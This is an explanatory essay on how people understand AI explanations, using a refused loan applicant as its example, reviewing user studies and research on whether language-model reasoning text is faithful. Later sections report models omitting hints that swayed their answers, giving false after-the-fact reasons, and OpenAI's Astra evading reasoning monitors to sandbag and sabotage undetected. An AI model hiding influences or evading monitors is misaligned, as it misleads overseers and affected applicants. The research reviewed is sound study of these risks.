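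People did not rate the decision tree's step-by-step explanation clearly higher than no explanation, even though several of the statements were about whether they could follow or repeat the assistant's steps. The tree was a flow chart with three true-or-false tests, about as long as Ana's path. Its ratings also varied much more than those for case-based explanations, which suggests that some people found the flow chart much easier than others did.

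Wording also seems to matter. The percentages of experts and the probabilities gave people much the same kind of information, but the version with experts, which was written as a sentence, scored 21 points higher (*p* = 0.025). Part of the difference may be that people trust experts more than a table of numbers.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took or how often they followed the assistant. People who gave higher ratings did answer slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, compared with 0.56 between ratings and trust. Even the 0.15 correlation may not mean that understanding helped, because participants saw their score after every question, and doing well could have led them to rate the explanations higher. In this experiment, the benefits of counterfactuals that Silva and colleagues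 highlight appeared only in the ratings.

### What clinicians prefer

Professionals who might use these explanations at work have their own preferences. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for *Clinicians' Voice* and showed them a simple example with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of short weighted rules.

The clinicians tended to prefer the chart because they could take it in at a glance. But its simplicity made some suspicious, and one found it almost "not believable" for a complex decision. Two of the ten who discussed the formats said they already knew this kind of chart, which may have influenced their choice.

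Rules reminded participants of their own way of making decisions. Some said that rules made a prediction more believable and gave them a sense of control, although two worried that a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. Counterfactuals took longer to understand but offered more insight. One objection was that they draw attention from the actual patient to a hypothetical one.

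Clinicians also wanted to know how certain the model was, as well as seeing an explanation. Participants in the experiment by Silva and colleagues gave probabilities a low rating, but they saw probabilities instead of an explanation. About half of the clinicians asked, without prompting, about the model's background, such as the data used to train and test it.

Röber and colleagues suggest using importance scores for quick decisions, and rules or counterfactuals for detailed analysis and audits. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on what a few clinicians said they liked, not on a test of which format helped them treat patients. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six written explanations of decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Explanations that contrast the outcome with an alternative were not generally the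 most popular or the easiest to understand, and people's judgements depended on who they were and the kind of decision being explained.

### Liking an explanation without predicting better

We can compare ratings and predictions if the same people provide both. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether a simulated app would judge that someone had drunk too much to drive. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had a full stomach.

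Participants first predicted the app's answer in 40 cases. After each one, they saw the correct answer with one of three messages:

- a counterfactual, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit
- a "because" statement, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"
- the outcome alone, such as "John is over the limit".

They then predicted another 40 cases without feedback or explanations. Finally, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app, each on a scale from 8 to 40.

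| Message | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" statement | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome alone | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with "because" statements and trusted the app more, but they did not predict its answers significantly better. Counterfactuals did improve predictions compared with showing only the outcome (*p* = 0.003), but by fewer than four correct answers out of 80.

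People rated the "because" statements lowest for both satisfaction and trust, although those who saw them predicted at least as well as those who saw only the outcome. Warren and colleagues suggest that the statements disappointed people because they added no information. The case already showed that John had drunk 4 units, while the counterfactual also showed that 3 would have been few enough.

We can't infer much about decision paths from this comparison. A "because" statement for Ana would be "the bank refused you because your income is 42,000", without the 50,000 threshold. Her decision path includes the threshold, so it contains much of what made the counterfactual more informative.

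Participants also predicted better when a question asked them to consider gender or a full stomach than when it asked about weight or drinking time. They improved with practice on the yes-or-no inputs but not on the numerical ones. A loan applicant deals mostly with numbers, so an explanation of a loan decision may be harder to learn from than one about simple categories.

Other studies have found that felt and tested understanding differ. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, the survey of user studies, reports that explanations generally make people feel that they understand more but have mixed effects on tested understanding. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. The survey also describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which showing people the inside of a model improved their tested understanding but did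 not make them feel that they understood it better.

The survey also describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which people rated their own understanding lower after they had to apply it. Psychologists call the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. A bank that wants to know whether its letters are clear should therefore ask applicants to use the explanation, for example by predicting the decision at a slightly higher income, before asking whether they understood it.

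### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Someone can understand everything an explanation shows and still draw a false conclusion from it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that predicted disease risk, which was a decision tree for about half of them and a logistic regression for the rest.

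Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. Each explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, a chart of overall feature importance shows that the model relies most on glucose, but not whether higher insulin raises the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct when it contained the answer |
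|---|---|
| A plot of how two features affect the prediction | 85% |
| Feature importance for the whole model | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The whole model | 50% |

People did much worse when the explanation did not contain the answer. Even with counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39% recognized that they could not infer the answer. Many assumed that the features shown in a counterfactual or a plot were the most important ones. Across all eight statements, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times on average, although it was correct for four.

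Confidence was a poor guide to understanding. Among people shown feature importance or the whole model, those who wrongly thought the explanation gave an answer were more confident than those who noticed that it didn't.

Decision trees tended to lead people to assume, mistakenly, that the feature in the first question was the most important one. In the bank's tree, that feature is missed payments. Ana could read her path correctly and still conclude that her payment record mattered most to her refusal, although the tree would have refused her whatever her record was. Overall, people who saw explanations of the decision tree were also less likely to notice missing information than those who saw explanations of the logistic regression.

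The results of Xuan and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that explanations that are easier to understand are also more likely to mislead. The whole model was among the hardest formats to understand, but people were not clearly better at noticing what it left out than with the two easier formats. People who understood more of what the explanations showed also didn't do significantly worse on the missing information. The safer conclusion is that people can still misread an explanation that is easy to read.

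They recommend stating an explanation's limits and combining it with other kinds of explanation. The bank could add a sentence to Ana's letter saying that the order of the tests does not show how much each one mattered. It could also give her the two-feature sufficient reason, which would correct the mistake directly.

### Whether people decide better

A loan officer's decisions depend on how good the model's advice is and on which advice the officer follows. Suppose the model recommends either approval or refusal. Let *q* be the share of its advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that the officer follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice that the officer follows. Then

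share of correct decisions = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*).

Researchers call a high *b* over-reliance and a low *a* under-reliance. They call trust well calibrated when people mostly follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

An explanation can improve decisions without improving calibration. If the model is right 70% of the time and the officer follows 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, the officer makes 71% of decisions correctly. Suppose an explanation makes the officer follow all advice more often, and these figures rise to 90% and 60%. The share of correct decisions rises to 75%, although the officer now accepts more wrong advice. To show that an explanation improved people's judgement, a study therefore has to report separately how often they followed right and wrong advice.

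*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making* (2021) compared people who made decisions alone with people who saw an AI's predictions, with or without an explanation. Predictions tended to improve decisions, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change that ability.

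In *Are Explanations Helpful*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested whether the subject makes a difference. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. People generally felt they knew more about reoffending than about forests. In each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw one of four kinds: feature importance, feature contribution (how each feature affected the individual prediction), similar past cases or a counterfactual.

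The researchers looked for three benefits: better understanding of the model, awareness of when it was uncertain, and calibrated trust. In the reoffending task, feature contributions provided more of these benefits than the other formats. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration, even though they are supposed to resemble how people explain things to each other. In the forest task, *Are Explanations Helpful* reports that many explanations provided none of the three benefits.

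This is probably because people need some knowledge of the subject to judge an explanation. Someone with ideas about why people reoffend may notice when a model relies on an odd factor, but couldn't check an explanation about forests in the same way without knowing something about them. If so, an experienced loan officer could get more from a feature chart than a member of the public in an online experiment would.

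### Four formats for loan decisions

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested explanations of an AI's advice on loan applications. They divided 288 people into six groups. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's advice without an explanation, and the other four each saw the advice explained by past examples, feature importance, rules or counterfactuals. The advice came with the AI's confidence in each prediction and its overall accuracy. Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided eight more without it. Most had little experience of approving loans.

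No format significantly improved accuracy under the researchers' own standard. Because they were testing five hypotheses with this kind of analysis, they required a *p*-value below 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05 to reduce the risk of a chance result. Counterfactuals came closest (*p* = 0.015), followed by feature importance (*p* = 0.035). Rules did not show even this weaker sign of a benefit. If the estimated effect of counterfactuals is real, it would raise a success rate of 60% to about 69%, a useful improvement.

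A further analysis separated the AI's right advice from its wrong advice. People distinguished between the two better with counterfactuals (*p* = 0.005). Counterfactuals had an effect of +0.87 on the accuracy of people's decisions, measured in log-odds, and this effect was 0.84 lower when the AI was right. If +0.87 is the effect when the AI was wrong, as seems likely from these figures, counterfactuals helped people reject wrong advice and made almost no difference to how often they accepted right advice (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03).

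Cau and Spano interpret the second figure as a sign that counterfactuals may sometimes confuse people when the AI is right, but an overall effect close to zero does not show this. The more encouraging interpretation, that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance, also needs to be confirmed in a new experiment, because the researchers ran several exploratory comparisons and some could have produced striking results by chance.

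Participants still found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance (*p* = 0.015), even though counterfactuals had the most promising effect on decisions. Silva's and Warren's participants had rated counterfactuals highest, which shows how much ratings depend on the task and presentation. Warren and colleagues' counterfactuals, for example, were single sentences that changed one input.

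The AI's confidence had a larger effect than any format. When it was high, the odds of people following the advice were about 3.4 times higher than when it was low, and people found the decisions less mentally demanding. Silva and colleagues' participants had rated probabilities as the worst explanation, but the loan study suggests that a similar number can strongly influence what people do. A bank should check that confidence scores are accurate before displaying them. For example, about 90% of the predictions marked "90% confident" should be right.

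### Whether thinking style matters

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys working through difficult problems. People who score high on it would plausibly study an explanation more carefully and benefit more from it. Cau and Spano measured the trait with a six-item questionnaire and divided participants into low and high groups.

Among people who saw explanations, the two groups were about equally accurate (*p* = 0.78) and found the task about equally demanding (*p* = 0.47). A large difference in accuracy is unlikely, since the margin of error extends only to about 25% higher odds of a correct decision for the high group. But this test pooled all the explanation formats, so a particular format could still suit one group better.

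Both groups also ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy third. The researchers had expected people with a low need for cognition to use the explanation only as a last resort.

Some earlier studies that Cau and Spano review found differences between people with different thinking styles. In a nutrition experiment, people with a high need for cognition did better than others when the system interrupted quick judgements and made them think. In another experiment, these people learned more than others from explanations given without a recommendation. Participants in both experiments had to do some of the reasoning themselves. In the loan study, participants saw the advice and explanation straight away, so thinking style may have had less effect on their behaviour.

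### Why explanations can make bad advice more convincing

One reason for explaining advice is to help people notice when it is wrong, but the evidence that explanations do this is weak. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several explanations in a game and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. They did help people finish faster, so an employer who measured only speed could wrongly conclude that they had worked.

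The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were less able to spot its errors. It also covers a study in which explanations helped beginners but made experts perform worse. But several studies found that explanations improved decisions about texts, where a person can read the highlighted words and judge whether they matter.

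Even highlighted text can fail. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment on matching academic papers with reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights found them helpful, and the explanations made people more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse.

One problem is that people may change their own reasoning to match the model's. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found that people who saw LIME explanations began to weigh information more like the AI did. They also revised their beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, people's tendency to accept evidence that fits what they already believe. A loan officer who distrusts applicants with high debts might readily accept a chart showing that Ana's debt ratio counted against her, without asking whether 40% is a sensible limit.

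Fok and Weld (2023) offer a general reason for these disappointing results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. Being easy to interpret or showing the AI's reasoning is not enough. For example, if a program reports that a maze has an exit, a drawing of the route lets anyone check the answer, but a list of the features that influenced the program does not.

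The officer can compare Ana's decision path with her documents. If her payslips show an income of 52,000 instead of the recorded 42,000, the refusal was a mistake and the officer can correct it. But if the record is accurate, the path provides no evidence about whether someone with her debts and income will repay.

For that, the officer needs information that the tree doesn't have. The path can at least show the officer what to ask about. Ana's income falls below the last threshold, so the officer could ask whether it is about to change, and might learn that she has already signed a contract for a better-paid job.

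## Reasoning steps written by language models

A bank could also use a language model to make its loan decisions. Before refusing Ana a loan, the model might write that one missed payment is a minor concern, that her debt ratio of 45% is high and that her income of 42,000 leaves little room for another loan. This reasoning looks much like her decision path, since both have a few ordered steps that end in the outcome.

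A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the prompt and what it has written so far, picks one and repeats. Reasoning text is what the model writes before its answer. Developers used to get it by asking a model to think step by step. Many now train models to produce it through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn this way to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

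A tree's path is the computation that produced the decision, but reasoning text is output that the later computation may or may not use. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the process as two steps. A model *M* receives an input *x* and writes reasoning text *c*, then produces an answer *y*:

*c* ~ *M*(· | *x*)

*y* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *c*)

The sign ~ means the model draws its output from the probabilities it has calculated. The second line contains *x* as well as *c*, so the whole application can still affect the answer. If the application includes Ana's postcode, the postcode could change the decision without appearing in the reasoning text. The model could also write a sentence about her income that has no effect on the answer.

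Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025; "CoT" stands for "chain of thought") examined 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text in their models or datasets. It estimates that 244 of them treated the text as a way to make a model interpretable. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

### Which sentence depends on which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. They first had to find the real influences:

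1. Have a model solve a problem, and split its reasoning text into sentences.
2. Choose one sentence as the target.
3. Delete one earlier sentence, keep all the others, and have the model write the target again.
4. If the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, the target depends on the deleted sentence.
5. Put the sentence back and repeat with another.

If *q* is the problem and *s*₁, *s*₂, … are the sentences, the target *s*ₜ depends on *s*꜀ when

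*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) and *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*꜀) differ in meaning.

The method can't test the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again. The researchers made the model always pick the most likely token, so chance could not change the result. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. The researchers used only clear cases, rated 2 or lower or 8 or higher.

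They applied this to 15 school mathematics problems that the models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had both solved correctly. They built 50 questions from the results. Each question showed the reasoning text up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which would change the target if deleted. Participants also saw how the changed target would begin.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

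- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence restating the problem, including the length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it mentions the 60 metres. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no real difference, probably because the model could still read the length in the problem.

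Eighty people answered all 50 questions. They had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as a first language, and the best scorers earned a bonus. On average they got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI more often. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

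Agreement among participants was also a poor sign of accuracy. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

### Whether the test is fair

Readers normally judge whether one sentence supports another, but in this test they must judge whether deleting a sentence would change what the model writes next. Sentence B supports the target, but the model could write the target without it. Someone could follow all of the arithmetic, and even catch a mistake in it, and still fail the test. The low scores therefore don't show that people can't understand the model's solutions.

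Deleting one sentence at a time also misses influences that overlap. The bank's tree would still refuse Omar if he fixed only one of his three problems, so changing one feature at a time would make it seem that none of them mattered. Similarly, if a reasoning text states a fact twice, deleting only one copy may not change the answer.

Some of the correct answers would be almost impossible to find by reading. In a question about discounted glasses, the model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" That sentence depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total. Most participants sensibly guessed a sentence that calculated the discounted price. But in a question about a dance class, "Let me calculate 25% of 16" depended on the sentence that worked out that 16 students remained, and at least half of the participants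 chose correctly.

The glasses question supports the researchers' argument, though it may seem unfair. If a model's decision to check its work can depend on a phrase like "Okay, let's see", then reading the text for its meaning won't show how the model produced it.

A bigger limitation is that the test measures only the effect on the next sentence. A small change in probabilities can replace one likely sentence with another without changing the model's answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) instead uses resampling, which means having the model continue many times from different points in the text and comparing the final answers. Ana would want to know whether a step affected her refusal rather than the wording of the next line, and resampling comes closer to showing that.

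The result also varied with the model. Participants scored 37.8% on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on text from Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Each model had only about 25 questions, so a few unusual ones could shift these averages considerably.

The test therefore fairly measures whether people can read the text as a record of the computation, as they would a decision path, but not whether they understand the argument. Participants didn't take a similar test on a decision tree, but anyone who has the bank's three questions can work out exactly what would happen if one of them were missing.

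### Text that is useful to the model but tiring to read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people how easy reasoning text is to follow. They used questions about which events overlapped in time, each with a passage containing the relevant facts. One hundred people, in four groups of 25, each rated five examples of one kind of text:

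- raw reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1
- a summary of that text, written by another language model
- an explanation of the answer, which a language model wrote afterwards
- a checked text, which a program had built by picking out the relevant facts from the passage.

| Statement or question | Raw text | Summary | Explanation | Checked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
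| The reasoning is consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People rated the raw text the least clear and the most demanding. The researchers tested only the difference between raw and checked text for statistical significance, and it was significant on every measure.

When smaller models were trained on the four kinds of text, raw text produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, while checked text was among the least useful. A developer who trains a model only to answer correctly therefore has little reason to expect readable reasoning.

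These ratings measure only how well people felt they understood, and that feeling can be misleading. Participants gave the checked texts 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, but a program had assembled those texts from the passage, and they did not record any language model's reasoning. A bank that replaced raw reasoning with a tidy summary would probably get better ratings from applicants too, whether or not the summary was accurate.

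### Missing steps and confident wording

Readers also have to notice when the reasoning is bad. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one case each, with a picture, a short scenario and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained an error the researchers had added, and participants said whether they saw a factual or logical error.

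| Reasoning text | Reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were much harder to spot than the other errors. When a step was missing, 39.4% of people reported an error, but this probably overstates how many noticed the gap, since 15.5% reported an error in sound text. Some who reported no error may have thought the missing step was too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were also the most common error in reasoning from six models, so readers tend to overlook the kind of error they are likely to meet.

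Suppose a language model applied the bank's policy to Ana and wrote only that her debt ratio was above 40%, so the bank must refuse her. This explanation leaves out the income test. Nothing in it is false, and Ana would have to know the policy to notice the missing step.

The researchers also varied the tone. When the wording was confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"), 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 50.4% when it was hedged ("might"). Confident wording did not make people trust the system more. These averages appear to include the sound texts, so the lower figure for confident wording may partly reflect fewer false alarms, although the researchers found the effect was strongest for missing steps.

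People who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, nearly as high as people who saw text without errors. Those who reported an error rated it at 1.99. Noticing an error probably reduces trust, but people who distrust AI may also look harder for errors.

### Hints that the text doesn't mention

A reader who knows the subject may notice a missing step, but can't detect an influence that the text doesn't show. Researchers test for such influences by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer and the reasoning text doesn't mention the hint, they call the text unfaithful.

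In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main experiment used multiple-choice questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints were tags marking the wrong answer as verified, and others were statements that a user who is usually correct believed that answer.

With ordinary instructions, the models' responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%, *p* = 0.38).

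The 20.7% is a share of all trials, including those where the hint had no effect, so it doesn't show that the other 79% of responses hid an influence. In one trial, a tag pointing to another answer had no influence on a model, which expanded "GDP" correctly and didn't mention the tag.

The paper's other counts give a better estimate. In 382 trials, a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. None of these trials came from a third condition, where the instructions told models to report hints and every response counted as mentioning one. All 382 therefore came from the 3,819 trials with ordinary or monitoring instructions, or 10% of them. This estimate may still be too high, because a model can pick the same wrong answer without a hint.

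The instruction to report hints had drawbacks. In a follow-up experiment, it raised the rate at which models chose the hinted answer from 29.5% to 53.2%. Responses also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. But Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", so a response saying there were no hints could have counted as reporting one.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4% of the answers in the ordinary condition were yes. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out. That conclusion is too strong, as Mehta partly acknowledges, because the question suggests that there was a hint, and a model can answer correctly by rereading the original question.

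In a smaller experiment, models chose the hinted answer in 45.5% of trials when the hint was a user's belief and in 40.9% when it came from a textbook. They mentioned the user's belief in 43.6% of trials and the textbook in 71.8%. If a loan officer added "she looks risky to me" to Ana's application, the remark could affect the model's decision without appearing in its reasoning.

The wording of a hint can also change the results. *Lie to Me* (2026) used more explicit hints than an earlier Anthropic study, such as describing an expert as a Stanford professor. It warns that this may make models more likely to follow the hints and to mention them. A single percentage therefore can't show how faithful a model's reasoning is in general.

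### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests don't distinguish unfaithful text from incomplete text. A model performs a huge number of calculations, so any readable account of them has to leave some out. Their hint test on three small models classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then examined those texts in other ways.

In the first test, researchers replaced all of the model's written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in up to 60% in one.

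Next, they sampled many reasoning texts for the same question. If *n* of the samples follow the hint and *c* of those mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* texts mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 2 of 10 texts mention the hint, one text has a 20% chance of mentioning it, but a set of five has a chance of 1 − 56/252, or 78%. With a hint from a professor, one model reached almost 90% at 16 texts, while the other two stayed below 50%. More samples hardly helped the small models when the hint was a hidden tag or a mark beside the answer.

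Finally, they separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning text. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer, *x* the plain question and *c* its reasoning text, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the text it leads to. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

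For example, the probability might normally be 10%, rise to 30% if the researchers add the hint but keep the old text, and rise to 40% if they keep the plain question but use the new text. The direct effect would then be 20 percentage points and the indirect effect 30. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the texts didn't mention the hint. The texts therefore influenced the answers, rather than only justifying answers that were already fixed.

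The language model that judged whether a text mentioned a hint was unreliable. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The researchers repeated the first of these checks using only texts that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful text is more useful to researchers than to Ana. Suppose the officer's remark led the model to write three reasons for refusing her, and those reasons then produced the refusal. The text would have contributed to the decision, but she still wouldn't learn about the remark. Another of 16 samples might have mentioned the remark, but the bank sends her only one.

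### Asking the model afterwards

Ana might instead ask the model why it refused her. Its reply would be new text, which could differ from the reasoning that came before the decision.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning text of three models. They used 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Without an insertion, the models included Einstein, or the equivalent expected item for other requests, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a first-person reason to leave the item out, as if the model had written it. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused Einstein's name). Afterwards, they asked the models why the item was missing.

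| Model | Still included the item: extreme / plausible | Gave the inserted reason when asked: extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The inserted text strongly affected the answers, which is further evidence that models use their reasoning text. But when the models later explained their answers, they usually gave some other reason, such as that the list favoured a diversity of fields.

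The second pair of percentages may be too low. The researchers describe asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 trials with an inserted reason, which would include trials where the item was still on the list and the model had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in more than 40% of its trials with plausible reasons. The researchers also counted a reply only if it both repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Neither point could explain the 1.0% for Qwen3-8B, which left out the item in more than 90% of its trials with extreme reasons.

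Extreme reasons are also a special case, because developers train models not to express hatred of humans. The results for plausible reasons are more relevant to a bank, but they vary too much between models to support a general rule. If the bank has kept the original reasoning text, it should give Ana that text rather than generate a new explanation with the model.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

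The hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested harder ones. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as solving a riddle in an email and adding 4 to the result.

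METR used a strict definition of faithfulness, under which the model must acknowledge the clue in its text, and a relaxed one, under which the text only has to show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7. The text fails the strict definition because it is wrong about where the numbers came from, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

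METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the models to use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly failed the relaxed definition of faithfulness. Under the strict definition, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

METR also had a second language model read the reasoning text and judge whether the first model had used a clue or solved the problem itself. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It detected about 99% even when the clues were trivial, because text that jumps to the answer of a very hard problem looks suspicious even if it doesn't mention a clue.

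These figures come from favourable conditions. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them write about the clues more. The detector would produce many false alarms if cheating were rare. If 10 of 1,000 solutions used a clue, it would catch about 10 but also flag about 38 that did not use one.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which is about Anthropic's earlier hint study, similarly expects reasoning text to be most useful for detecting complicated plans, because a model would have to work them out in writing.

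This is a good reason for a developer to read reasoning text when looking for sabotage or cheating, but it is less reassuring for a loan applicant. A model may be able to compare three numbers with three thresholds, or react to a postcode or an officer's remark, without writing it down, because these tasks are easy. A missing influence would also be harder to detect than in METR's test, because refusing an applicant with high debts and a modest income doesn't look suspicious.

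### What OpenAI found in its own model

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that Astra's reasoning text is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI's model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

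When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. These tasks may not have needed much written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning, which fits METR's argument.

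The evidence comes mainly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide something, so it doesn't show how often Astra's reasoning misleads ordinary users. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, but still concludes that developers need ways to check a model besides reading its reasoning.

A bank can test the effect of a postcode directly, as with any other model, but it should repeat the test many times because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If the model refuses Ana in 80 of 100 runs with her own postcode and in 50 of 100 with a different one, the postcode affects her chances, even if it never appears in the reasoning text.

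## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Ana's right to an explanation depends on where she lives. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all have rules on explaining refusals like hers, but none requires any particular one of the four formats. The rules set conditions that an explanation must meet, and an explanation that meets them in one place can fail to meet them in another.

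### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that software made alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Ana qualifies if nobody at the bank had a real say in the decision to refuse her.

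Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained, because it mentions such an explanation only in its introduction, which isn't binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that people do have this right.

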